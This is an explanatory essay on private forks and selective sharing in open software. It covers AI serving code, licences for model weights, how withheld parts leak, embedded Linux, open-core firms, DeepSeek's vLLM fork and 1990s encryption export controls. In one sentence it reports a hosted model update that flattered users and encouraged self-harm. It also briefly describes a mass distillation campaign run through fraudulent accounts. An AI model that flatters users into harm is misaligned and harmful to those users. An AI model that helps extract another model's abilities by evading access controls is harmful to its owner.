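# Private forks of open AI projects: sharing some advances and withholding others

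## What a private fork is, and what a lab can hold back

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and share. AI labs train and run their models with open-source programs that outsiders wrote, and many labs also put their own models online for anyone to download. An organisation that copies such a project and changes the copy for its own use, without publishing all the changes, has a private fork. Organisations often withhold changes for commercial reasons, but sometimes a lab judges that an improvement would help criminals or hostile states, so it withholds that one and publishes the harmless ones. The question is then whether withholding it slows misuse, and if so, for how long and for whom.

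In a hypothetical case, a lab copies an open model-serving program, the software that loads a trained model onto chips and answers users' requests. Its engineers rewrite a slow step so that the program answers twice as fast. They also add a tool that uses the model to search other people's code for security flaws. The lab publishes the speed-up but keeps the tool private.

The lab's copy is a fork, and the public version it was copied from is upstream. To publish the speed-up, the lab sends the changed lines to upstream's maintainers, who decide what goes into the public version. If they like the change, they merge it, meaning they add the new lines to the shared code, and everyone who downloads the next release gets a faster program. The lab also has to merge upstream's improvements into its fork, or the fork falls behind. Contributing the speed-up while withholding the tool is selective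 upstreaming.

AI labs both share advances and withhold them. The vLLM project, which maintains an open model-serving program, reported that the speed-ups behind a first-place result in an independent speed ranking were all in the public version or on their way into it. The Chinese lab DeepSeek runs its models on a heavily customised fork of the same program.

Private forks are common and take work to maintain. The Linux Foundation (2026), an industry consortium that supports open projects, surveyed organisations in November 2025, and *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports the answers of 567 of them. About 49% contribute their changes back and 45% maintain private forks. The average organisation keeps 86 forks, each of which takes about 60 hours of labour per release cycle. The main reasons for keeping them are custom features (54%), fit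 with internal systems (44%) and security or compliance (37%). Keeping a capability away from attackers is not on that list, though some respondents may have counted it as security. The Linux Foundation has an interest in showing that contributing is worthwhile, so the exact hours deserve some doubt. But a fork needs more work after every upstream release, which gives a lab a standing reason to contribute whatever it does not need to keep private.

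### What licences require

A licence gives people permission to copy a program, sometimes with conditions. The MIT licence has hardly any. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* grants the right to use, change and sell the software "without restriction" as long as every copy keeps the copyright notice. The Apache licence also lets people distribute a changed version without giving the changes back to the project. The Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* says, "You can keep your changes a secret if you like."

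The GNU General Public License (GPL) is stricter. It is a copyleft licence, which means that anyone who distributes a changed version must also provide its source code under the same terms. This requirement applies only to versions that are distributed. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance* describes the freedom to share modified versions "with anyone, or no one". A company can therefore run a changed GPL program on its own server and let the public use it there without publishing its source code, because it isn't distributing copies of the program.

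To close that gap, the Free Software Foundation, which also publishes the GPL, wrote a variant for network software, the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL. Section 13 requires anyone who modifies the program to offer the source of the modified version to everyone who uses it over a network.

| Licence | The lab runs its changed version only for itself | Outsiders use it on the lab's server | The lab hands out copies |
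|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No duty | No duty | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache | No duty | No duty | Acknowledge the original; changes may stay secret |
| GPL | No duty | No duty | Give recipients the source |
| AGPL | No duty to the public | Offer those users the source | Give recipients the source |

Even the AGPL would let the lab in the example withhold a good deal. If only its own staff run the flaw-finding tool, the lab does not have to release anything to the public. If the tool is a separate program that ships alongside the server, the licence does not cover it. The list of flaws the tool finds is output, which the Free Software Foundation placed outside the licence unless it contains licensed material.

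### Why weights and training data fit these rules poorly

Licences of this kind were written for source code, which the AGPL defines as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications". It is hard to say what that form is for a trained model. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its answers. Someone can adapt the model a little by fine-tuning the weights, which means training them further on extra examples, but changing what the model learned in the first place requires the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power.

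The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, an open-source AI system must come with its parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for training and running it, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release all the training data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation argues that training data is not source code, and sorts it into four classes: data that anyone may reshare, which the developer must share; public data that others can inspect; data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee; and data that nobody may lawfully pass on, such as medical records. For the last three classes, a full description or a pointer to the source is enough.

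*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft licences, disagrees. The charity argues that an equivalent dataset is not the original one, so nobody can repeat the process the developer used to build the system. The paper adds that releasing only the weights, only the training code or only the dataset does not enable anyone else to reconstruct the model.

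Most "open" models fall well short of either standard. They are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters. Developers often share nothing else, so an ordinary open-weight release is already selective. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lists what researchers usually lack: the training data, the decisions about what went into it, the procedures for tuning the model with human ratings, and the computing set-up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also note that developers often call a release open when they have shared only the weights.

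The law on licensing model weights is also unsettled. An open-source licence relies on copyright: copying needs the owner's permission, and the owner attaches conditions to it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with applying this to weights. Copyright protects human authorship, but weights are produced by a training run rather than a person. If nobody owns a copyright in them, a copier needs no permission and the conditions may bind no one. It is also unclear what counts as a derivative of a model. A fine-tuned version probably does, but the model's outputs, or a new model trained on them, may or may not. Nor does the model's licence give permission from whoever holds rights in the training data. No court has settled these points, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*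 (2026) finds no agreement in the field on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights.

Developers use them anyway. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues counted 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT among the 500 most-downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A lab that fine-tunes one of those models in private does not have to publish the result. Some developers write their own licences that ban certain uses, but the bans are hard to enforce once the model file is released. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. Licences therefore have little effect on what a lab keeps back, which is mostly the lab's own choice.

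### What a lab can keep, and in what way

A lab may withhold code, such as the flaw-finding tool, or model weights or training data. It may withhold a method, such as the recipe for training a model that is good at finding flaws, or the sequence of steps that makes a mediocre model good at it. It may also withhold its own evaluations of what its system can do, or a list of flaws discovered in other people's software that the owners have not yet repaired.

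The things a lab can hold back differ in how they leak and how long they stay valuable. Code, weights and data are files, so a thief needs a copy, which is as good as the original. A method or test result can be explained in a conversation, and an engineer who changes jobs takes that knowledge along. A list of flaws becomes less useful to attackers as the owners fix the flaws, but stolen weights don't lose value this way.

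Labs also hold things back in different ways. They may keep some parts permanently and delay others, as in a staged release, where the developer publishes a system in steps, usually from weaker versions to stronger ones. They can redact a paper or code, publishing it with the dangerous passages cut out. They can also give a part only to chosen people. If those people are defenders and the public gets the same capability later, the interval is called a defender-first window.

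Hosted access is partway between withholding a model and sharing it. Users send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back without ever having a copy of the model, and the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this control can be useful. OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this if users had downloaded the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

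Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that an open release has no "undo" function. A lab that starts by withholding can change its mind later, and this asymmetry is the main argument for going slowly. The paper recommended staged release and controlled access for researchers to get some of the benefits of openness at less risk, and called for standards on which components a developer may safely release, and in which combinations. Because a decision to withhold can be reversed, an outsider often cannot tell a delay from a permanent refusal while it lasts, and the lab may not know either.

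### How a withheld part gets out

Secrecy ends by four routes, and a lab has quite different amounts of control over them.

Re-derivation means that someone else independently rediscovers or rebuilds the part, and the lab can do almost nothing about it. For example, another team might build its own flaw-finding tool, perhaps because the idea was obvious once models could read code well, and then publish it. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, which gives a rough idea of how soon a general ability appears elsewhere.

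In a leak or theft, an insider posts the original file or an intruder copies it, so no further research is necessary. The lab's own security determines whether the file spreads, at least until the first copy is on a public site.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires some of the other's abilities. Labs openly distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. A rival can also distill a model through hosted access, by sending it a very large number of well-chosen requests and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and when Anthropic released a new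 model during MiniMax's campaign, the lab moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The accusation and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability the rivals gained. Still, the episode shows that a lab can keep every file secure and rivals can still copy some of a model's abilities, a risk that doesn't apply to tools outsiders can't query.

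The last route is inference from what the lab shared. An attacker who compares a program before and after a repair can often work out the flaw and use it against everyone who has not updated. In the invented example, the published speed-up might contain a stray setting that refers to the hidden tool. Even if the lab only announced that the tool works, rivals would learn that trying to build one would not be wasted effort. Selective sharing is more exposed to inference than full secrecy, because the shared work was developed alongside the withheld work and may contain clues to it.

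### Who has to wait

Three groups want what the lab withheld. Skilled attackers are states, criminal groups or companies that can look for a substitute when the lab refuses them, meaning another route to a capability good enough for the same purpose. Casual misusers use a harmful capability only if it is easy to get. Defenders range from a bank's security team to a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program, and many of them are no better able to find a substitute than casual misusers are.

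*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a formal model of these delays, starting from the observation that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get what is withheld. A state agency may steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign lab's release. If it succeeds sooner than a volunteer does, the restriction has mostly delayed the volunteer. Commey does not conclude that labs should publish, since open release would also help casual misusers, who depend on it for access. But a claim that withholding delayed access by a year is incomplete unless it specifies whose access was delayed.

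Four questions therefore apply to every case, whether the withheld part is encryption code from the 1990s or a model from 2026:

1. What did the lab or author share?
2. What did they keep?
3. How long did the withheld part stay scarce?
4. Whom did that delay?

Documents usually show what the lab shared and what it kept. It takes more judgement to say when the withheld part stopped being scarce, because scarcity ends with the first adequate substitute, even if it isn't an exact copy, and adequacy depends on the purpose. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but not for breaking into a network or getting repairs installed. Leaks and open releases have dates, but an intelligence service that rebuilds a tool does not announce it. Skilled attackers therefore had a substitute by the time the first public one appeared, and possibly much earlier. Casual misusers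 may have to wait longer, because they can't use a public substitute that takes an expert a week to install. If nobody outside the lab wanted the withheld part, its scarcity delayed no one, however long it lasted.

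## Firms that publish part of their code: embedded Linux, open-core software and DeepSeek

Since at least the early 2000s, software firms have published some of their improvements to open programs and kept others private, nearly always for commercial reasons. Their experience shows what firms withhold when safety isn't a factor, how long they withhold it, and what they lose by doing so. AI labs have the same commercial reasons to withhold work, so the experience of these firms is the baseline for judging a lab's claim that it withheld something for safety.

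### Embedded Linux: about half published

Linux is an open operating system that anyone may adapt. Embedded Linux consists of versions that run inside devices built for one purpose, such as mobile phones, internet routers and machine controls. Companies write most of it, since a hobbyist with an ordinary PC has little use for it. Joachim Henkel, a management scholar in Munich, studied how these companies decide what to publish. He used the term "selective revealing" for publishing some developments and protecting others after weighing the commercial pros and cons.

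The main evidence is an online questionnaire, described in *Munich/MIT Survey* (Henkel and Tins, 2004), that ran from November 2003 to March 2004 and received 268 valid responses. These came from individuals, not firms, and about a quarter were from hobbyists or people who worked at universities and other non-profit organisations. Respondents selected themselves by following links on websites and mailing lists, and half came from a single site for embedded Linux developers. Henkel and Tins asked them to consider only code that would be useful to outsiders and to estimate what share of it their organisation made public.

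| Respondents | Answers to this question | Mean share published | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 39 | 57.5% | 60% |
| Makers of devices, chips and boards | 86 | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Universities and hobbyists | 51 | 92% | 100% |

*Patterns of Free Revealing* (Henkel, 2004) reports that 125 people at firms gave an average estimate of 49% for the share of their firms' code that was made public. The better-known version of the study, *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), rounds this to "about half". The figure is less reliable than it sounds because it rests on personal estimates rather than a count of code. The estimates also vary so much that few firms can have been close to the average.

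Interviews with twenty industry insiders in 2002 give a better idea of which half the firms kept. As Henkel found in *Software Development in Embedded Linux* (2003), firms shared generic code quite freely and held on to whatever set their product apart. MontaVista, for instance, wrote a change that lets an urgent task interrupt the core of Linux, and actively pushed it into the standard version. But a firm whose new driver contained details of a proprietary protocol could ship the driver in machine-readable form only. (A driver is the software that lets an operating system control a piece of hardware.)

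Firms published code mainly to get help from other developers. In *The Jukebox Mode of Innovation* (Henkel, 2006), about 70% of the respondents counted agreed that their firm published code because others fix bugs in it and share the fixes, and 68% because others develop it further. Henkel and Tins asked respondents about reasons for secrecy that were also commercial: competitors might learn from the code, customers might stop paying for it or want custom work kept private, and published code needs support. Respondents added a few more, including non-disclosure agreements and the fear that a large rival would find grounds for a patent suit. Nobody mentioned misuse, but the questionnaire did not ask about it, and code such as a vending machine driver gives little reason to worry about it.

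Linux's license, the GPL, requires firms to share source code only with recipients of the software, so firms could comply and still delay public release. They gave the code only to paying customers, typically device makers with no reason to pass it on. The public could get it once the device went on sale, on average about a year later, which was a useful lead in a fast-moving market. Henkel and two co-authors later wrote that the firms in the 2006 study mostly had a legal duty to disclose their code and could choose only when to do so. Much of the "protected" half was therefore only temporarily withheld.

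Henkel uses a model to explain why competitors would help each other. In it, two firms need the same two technologies, such as fast response and networking, but one firm's customers care more about response times and the other's about networking. Each firm can pay to develop a technology itself or copy its rival's published version for free. The outcome depends on how similar the firms' needs are, how much each technology adds to the value of the other, and how hard the firms compete.

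Henkel first supposes that both firms must publish everything. In most versions of the model, each firm then develops the technology it cares about more and copies the other technology, which saves both money. The products can also end up better than they would under secrecy, as long as the firms' needs differ enough and competition is not too fierce. Henkel then lets the firms choose, and finds stable outcomes in which both publish voluntarily. He calls this the jukebox mode of innovation, after a bar where each customer pays for a favourite song and everybody hears all of them. By the same reasoning, two AI labs selling nearly the same product to the same customers would have much less reason to share.

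### How component makers came to open their drivers

The firms in the later study, *The emergence of openness* (Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy, 2014), had a freer choice. They made processors, small circuit boards and data-acquisition cards for use in other firms' devices. By accepted practice they could supply a Linux driver without its source code, and they had traditionally kept their drivers closed. The researchers interviewed eight component makers and eight device makers that buy from such firms, then surveyed 192 component makers. They received 74 replies, 67 of them complete enough to analyse.

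Customers were the first to push firms to open their drivers. Buyers of Linux drivers expected the source code because the rest of Linux was open, although buyers of Windows drivers had never expected it. They wanted to fix bugs themselves, adapt the driver to their own device and depend less on the supplier. One American manager said that if the firm stopped providing source code, customers "would be on the phone in five minutes". After opening a few drivers, firms found that outsiders improved them and that the losses they had feared were often small. They then opened more, and customers came to expect source code from competing firms too.

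By 2006, 21 of the 67 firms published none of their driver code, 22 published some and 24 published all of it. Among the 35 firms that had already supplied Linux drivers in 2000, the average share of driver code published rose from 52% that year to 61% in 2006. Firms under more customer pressure were more likely to publish some code, but pressure did not predict how much. The amount depended on how long a firm had been publishing and on the technical help it expected in return. The link with how long a firm had been publishing is close to circular, because a firm that has published drivers for years will tend to have published a lot of them. The sample is also small and comes from one industry.

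On average, the firms made 57% of their driver code public but contributed only 22% to public projects. The rest of the public code was on company websites, where customers could download it but no outside maintainer had agreed to look after it. Openness appealed most to firms that were not technical leaders, because they had less to lose. Henkel and colleagues give the example of Intel, which opened its graphics drivers to compete with ATI and NVIDIA, whose products performed better.

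### Open core: a free base with paid extras

Some companies own the whole project and choose which parts to publish. In the open-core model, a company publishes a usable base under an open-source licence and sells extra features under a closed one. GitLab, whose software lets programmers store, test and release code together, has published its rule for deciding which features are free. It makes a feature open source if individual programmers are likely to care about it most, and puts it in a paid tier if managers or executives are.

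GitLab calls its paid features source-available, meaning that outsiders can read the code but need a subscription to use it lawfully. This works on companies with legal departments, but a criminal can copy the code and ignore the licence, so a lab could not use the same arrangement to keep people from misusing a dangerous feature.

GitLab has also promised users of its free version that it will not move an open feature into a paid tier, that most new features will be open, and that a feature meant for both versions will reach both on the same day. The last promise rules out the delays that embedded Linux firms relied on. Paid features can still become open. After the chief executive reviewed the pricing tiers, GitLab decided to open 18 of them, although DevClass reported that it wanted the community to help move them.

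A company that sells paid features faces an awkward decision when an outsider rebuilds one and offers it for the free version. GitLab lists twelve things it considers, including the quality of the code, whether many customers chose a paid tier for that feature, and whether an active fork already includes it. GitLab had received only two such submissions by December 2018. One was poor, and the other had copied GitLab's paid code "down to the last space".

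Users who think an owner has restricted its open code too much can develop their own version. HashiCorp makes Terraform, a program that companies use to set up servers and networks automatically. In 2023 it moved Terraform from an open-source licence to one that bars competitors from building rival products on new versions until some years have passed. The change could not apply to versions already released, so a group of users and rival companies copied the last open one and continued developing it as OpenTofu, a free competitor to Terraform.

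### Why a private fork becomes expensive

A fork usually takes little work at first. Suppose a lab changes twenty lines in the part of a model-serving program that decides which request to answer next. Over the next few months, the public project's developers split that part into two files, rename a function that the lab's lines depend on, and fix a security hole somewhere else. To get the fix, the lab has to rebase its changes, which means moving its twenty lines onto the new version.

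Version-control software automatically merges edits that don't overlap. Where the lab and the upstream project have edited the same lines, it reports a conflict, and an engineer has to work out what each version was meant to do and write a combined one. The engineer may not have looked at the lab's change for a year. Even edits that merge without a conflict can cause bugs when combined with new code, so the lab must test the whole program again. If the lab skips a few releases to save time, the next update brings in more upstream changes, and a bug could have come from any of them.

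*Moving Google toward the mainline* (Edge, 2021) reports a talk by two Google engineers, Andrew Delgadillo and Dylan Hatch, about Prodkernel, the company's internal fork of Linux. Prodkernel ran on most of the machines in Google's data centres and consisted of about 9,000 changes on top of an older public version. Google moved all of these changes to a newer version roughly every two years. This had long been difficult. *KS2009* (Linux Today, 2009) quotes an earlier account in which about 30 engineers worked on the kernel and moved to a new version about every 17 months, followed by "a long struggle to make everything work again".

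The gap tends to widen because of a choice each engineer faces. In Google's *An Upstream Friendly Source Control Model And Tooling* (2021), Delgadillo and Hatch explain that an engineer who has built a feature on a years-old kernel can adapt it to the current public version and offer it to the maintainers. This takes a lot of work now, and the maintainers may refuse the feature. The engineer can instead keep the feature internal and move it across at the next rebase, which also takes work, but later and with a certain result, so people understandably choose to wait. Every feature kept internal makes the next rebase larger, which leaves less time for contributing. Delgadillo and Hatch say that each rebase had involved more changes and taken longer than the one before, though they don't give the total hours.

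Google's remedy was a second kernel, Icebreaker, which follows every major public release and keeps each internal feature separate, so an engineer can offer one feature upstream without untangling it from the others. At the time of the talk, Google had dropped about 30 of the 9,000 changes because the public version now included them, which Delgadillo admitted was a small start. According to the slides, later upgrades each took less time than the public project's release cycle.

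Some embedded Linux firms avoided the problem by building each new product from the latest standard Linux instead of updating their previous version. Each new product then included, without extra work, any improvements they had already got into standard Linux.

The work of maintaining a private fork therefore gives a firm a reason to share its changes, but mainly early on. Once a fork has diverged for years, both maintaining it and contributing its changes back take a lot of work.

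### DeepSeek's engine and vLLM

DeepSeek ran into this problem with its inference engine, a private fork of vLLM. In February 2025, it spent a week releasing some of its internal software as separate libraries. A few weeks later, it said it had considered publishing the entire engine but decided against it.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for not publishing its inference engine. The engine was built on a copy of vLLM that was more than a year old, and DeepSeek had customised the code so heavily for its own models that outsiders would find it hard to extend. The engine also relied on internal systems, such as DeepSeek's tools for managing clusters of chips, and would need substantial changes to run elsewhere. Finally, the company described itself as a small research team without the time to maintain a large public project. It promised instead to turn reusable parts into independent libraries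 and to share design improvements and implementation details with existing projects.

These are ordinary problems for an old fork, and they are believable. They are also convenient for DeepSeek, which sells access to its models, so an engine that runs them cheaply is worth money to it. DeepSeek mentions neither competition nor misuse in its statement. The training data and the full training framework also remained restricted, according to Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech*.

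DeepSeek still had a good reason to help vLLM. It had released R1's weights, and a model that anyone can download gains more users if popular programs run it well. DeepSeek promised to coordinate with the open projects before future launches so that they could support each new model from the first day.

The public version improved quickly. In March 2025 five engineers from Red Hat, a software company and one of vLLM's main commercial contributors, described what it had taken to run R1. The model has 671 billion parameters and takes up 720 gigabytes, too much for a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The biggest gain they reported came from saving memory. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and while writing each one it refers to stored data about all the tokens before it. R1 compresses this data with a technique called multi-head latent attention. Once vLLM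 supported the technique, the number of tokens it could hold in memory rose from 67,000 to 650,000, which allows a server to work on more requests at once.

Engineers at Meta wrote vLLM's code for multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens per step instead of one. This made vLLM up to 20% faster when few requests were coming in. vLLM's developers were also adding code from DeepSeek's February release, including a faster routine for the compressed memory and a way to spread work evenly across machines.

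These figures describe individual techniques, and they come from a company that sells products based on vLLM. The memory figure measures capacity, so it does not mean vLLM became ten times faster. The Red Hat engineers do not compare vLLM with DeepSeek's private engine, so their account does not show how much of the engine's advantage remained. Some of the gains also did not depend on DeepSeek's engine code. DeepSeek had published the model and its design, and engineers at other companies wrote their own software to take advantage of them. Within weeks of the release, anyone serving R1 had a public substitute for at least part of what the private engine did.

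### What earns money and what does harm

In all these cases the firms withheld what customers would pay for or what rivals could use against them. What they withhold is sometimes also the most dangerous part, but there is no reason to expect this in general. GitLab, for example, offers the features it labels "Secure & Protect" only in its most expensive tier, because executives are the likely buyers. Those features help companies defend their software, so restricting them for commercial reasons delays defenders who cannot afford them. GitLab gives the top tier to open-source projects for free, but small businesses still have to pay.

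The opposite mismatch is also possible, since firms readily share efficiency improvements that help misusers as much as anyone. A fraud ring that runs an open-weight model on rented chips gets the same memory savings from vLLM as a hospital does. This makes each attempt cheaper without giving the model new abilities. The lower cost matters most for misuse that depends on volume, such as writing scam messages to thousands of people or searching many programs for flaws, and much less to someone who needs one correct answer that the model cannot give. A lab could reasonably decide that the benefit to everyone else outweighs this risk, but it should not treat a speed-up as harmless merely because the code contains nothing obviously dangerous.

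A lab that keeps a private fork has to do the most maintenance on changes to the shared code itself, such as a faster scheduler, which it must keep working with every upstream release. A separate program that searches for security flaws hardly touches the shared code, so upstream changes rarely break it. Model weights and lists of unrepaired flaws never need merging. A lab can therefore keep its most dangerous work private for years with almost no maintenance, while the work of maintaining its fork pushes it to publish ordinary engineering. This is mostly good for safety, but it also means that outsiders can learn very little about what else a lab has from a long record of contributing upstream.

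Commercial practice suits safety least well in deciding when to release code. An embedded Linux firm could release its code after a year because by then it had sold the device and moved on to the next. A method for attacking a widely used program may be just as dangerous after a year if the owners have not fixed the flaw. A lab that releases its work when it stops being profitable will sometimes do so too early, and will sometimes keep a harmless improvement from defenders because the improvement still sells.

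This makes it hard for outsiders to tell why a lab withheld something. If the withheld part is also valuable to competitors, the lab would probably have kept it anyway, so its stated concern about misuse is weak evidence of its motive. A lab gives stronger evidence of that concern when it gives up money, for example by refusing to sell a capability that customers have asked for.

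## Encryption code removed for export in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American programmers who published open software often had to leave out the encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Sending a strong encryption program abroad required a government licence, and posting the source code on a public internet server could count as sending it abroad. Programmers who wanted foreign users therefore published a version without the encryption. Their motive for withholding code is clearer than that of a firm protecting a product, because American companies mostly wanted to sell strong encryption to foreigners and lobbied against the rules.

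Unlike a flaw-finding tool, encryption is mainly a defence. The government worried that hostile states, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies and the police. But the export rules also kept strong encryption from foreign banks, universities and ordinary internet users who needed it to protect themselves from thieves.

### What a 40-bit key means

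Until late 1996 the State Department regulated encryption exports under its rules for arms. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that the official munitions list included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a feature that lets a third party, such as the police, obtain the key.

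A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. An attacker who tries them one by one will, on average, find the right one halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message that Netscape's browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 the security company RSA offered prizes for breaking keys of various lengths, and Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines. By then, a 40-bit product, which the government considered safe to export, gave little protection against a determined student. Volunteers needed about four months that year to find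 a 56-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, did it in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

### Kerberos: Bones and eBones

Kerberos is a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lets people prove who they are to computers on a network without sending their passwords across it. Version 4, which MIT released in January 1989, used an encryption method called DES, so MIT could not freely export it. According to *Kerberos 4*, a book chapter on the system, MIT's developers removed all the encryption code to make an exportable version called Bones. Programs written for Kerberos would run with Bones, but it gave them no security.

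Eric Young, a system programmer at Bond University in Australia, put the encryption back into Bones and called the result eBones. Oxbrow (1990), in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*, passed on Young's announcement of 12 September 1990 that the work was finished. eBones became available less than 20 months after Kerberos 4 came out. The repair took less time than that, because Young could not start until Bones was released.

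Young's files suggest that little was missing. One was a patch that put back the calls to the encryption routines, and another contained the routines themselves. Compressed, they came to about 49 kilobytes, compared with 666 for the whole of eBones. DES was a published American standard, so Young could write the routines without seeing MIT's, and Bones supplied the rest of the code. Kerberos 4's protocol was documented mainly through MIT's source code, so by publishing most of the code, MIT had also published most of the protocol's documentation.

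The first version of eBones was a rough substitute. Young's encryption routines were not yet compatible with MIT's, some remote-login and file-copying commands might fail when connecting to an American system, and Young had tested the programs on only one type of computer. Young hoped to check the routines against a copy of Kerberos that came with Ultrix, a commercial operating system, but that plan ran into trouble. Young later complained that, without a working American copy to test against, eBones could not be called a replacement for MIT's version. This hardly mattered to a university that wanted secure logins on its own network, but it was a serious limitation for anyone who had to connect to American machines.

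Other users could have restored the encryption themselves if MIT had left an interface for adding it. In October 1991 someone at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, wrote that they already had DES routines and only needed a clean interface for them. Oxbrow (1991), in *kerberos outside US*, pointed them to eBones. American developers generally could not supply such an interface because the export rules also covered software with "hooks" for adding encryption later (Demetriou, 1995, *Latest CERT advisory on telnet vs. Kerberos*). The lack of hooks made Bones harder to complete, though evidently not by much.

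News of the substitute spread slowly. In 1995, almost five years after Young's announcement, someone at a Mexican university asked the Kerberos mailing list how to get the full system despite the export rules. One reply warned that Bones provided no security, and *Exporting Kerberos* (Smxrgrav, 1995) recommended eBones as a full implementation. One user who had seen MIT's complete version running in Australia said that copies of it had also left the United States illegally.

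### Mozilla: encryption restored overnight

In 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing market share to Microsoft's, decided to publish its source code under the name Mozilla. It had to remove the code for SSL, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and the calls to it from other code. Netscape released the rest on 31 March.

The Mozilla Crypto Group, whose programmers were mostly in Australia, had already prepared to put SSL back. In April, LWN, a news site for Linux users, reported that the group planned to start with secure web connections and publish both finished programs and source code. The group avoided the US rules by working in Australia without American technical help. Tim Hudson led a team that restored full-strength SSL overnight and called the result Cryptozilla.

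The team was this fast because Young and Hudson had written SSLeay, a free version of SSL, in Australia several years earlier, and the team only had to connect it to Netscape's code. Linux Today's *Down Under and Out of Reach* reports that RSA, a leading American supplier of encryption software, opened an office in Brisbane to get around the export rules and hire both programmers.

A skilled programmer got past the missing code in a night, but people who used the official version waited much longer. Mozilla dates the release of the source code for SSL and for encrypted email to 11 February 2000, more than 22 months after the first release. Besides export law, the project faced a patent on RSA, the mathematical method that SSL used to exchange keys, which restricted open-source use in the US until September 2000.

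### PGP and the exception for books

The export rules did not apply to printed books. In 1994 the State Department let Phil Karn, an American engineer, export a textbook containing encryption source code, but not a floppy disk with the same code.

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is a program for encrypting email. Phil Zimmermann released it free in the US in June 1991, and copies were abroad within days. The US Customs Service investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. In 1997, PGP's makers used the export rules' exception for books to print the source code of a later version, PGP 5.0, in volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages and ship them to Europe. Over 70 volunteers spent more than 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, by the organisers' count. They had a legal international version within months.

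Most people would not scan 6,000 pages to get an email program, but only one group had to, and everyone else could download the result. Relying on difficulty to keep software scarce generally has this problem, because the difficulty delays the first copy but does very little to limit copying after that.

### The government's case for delay

By the late 1990s, strong encryption was clearly available outside the US. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 other countries, 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. At least 167 of them used one of five strong encryption methods. The 167 are a better measure of substitutes for American products, since many of the 805 may have been no stronger than what Americans could already export. However, the survey did not count users, and the government's case rested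 on how widely foreign products were used.

Encryption policy had to serve two opposing functions, called code making and code breaking in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, an overview by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. Officials knew that a foreign intelligence service or a careful criminal could get PGP. They wanted to delay strong encryption becoming the default in ordinary products, because most people, including many criminals, use whatever their software provides. An agency that collects messages in bulk loses access to far more of them when everyone encrypts by default than when a few experts do. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, agreed in 1996 that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, but recommended relaxing them.

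Web browsers are the best evidence that the government's export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad. From about 1995 to 2000, the exported versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers normally used 40-bit keys, though from 1997 they could switch to full-strength encryption when connecting to approved banks. A free Australian program called Fortify upgraded the exported Netscape browser to 128-bit keys, but users had to know that the browser was weak, find Fortify and install it. For foreigners who didn't install it, the delay lasted about five years.

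Encryption by default spread slowly after the government relaxed the export rules in 2000, which suggests that export law had not been the main obstacle. Gmail did not encrypt all its users' connections by default until 2010, and encrypted pages did not make up half of those loaded in Firefox until early 2017. Website owners had other reasons to wait, including the price of certificates and the extra computing that encryption once needed. The controls probably did delay strong default encryption abroad, but other causes delayed it for much longer.

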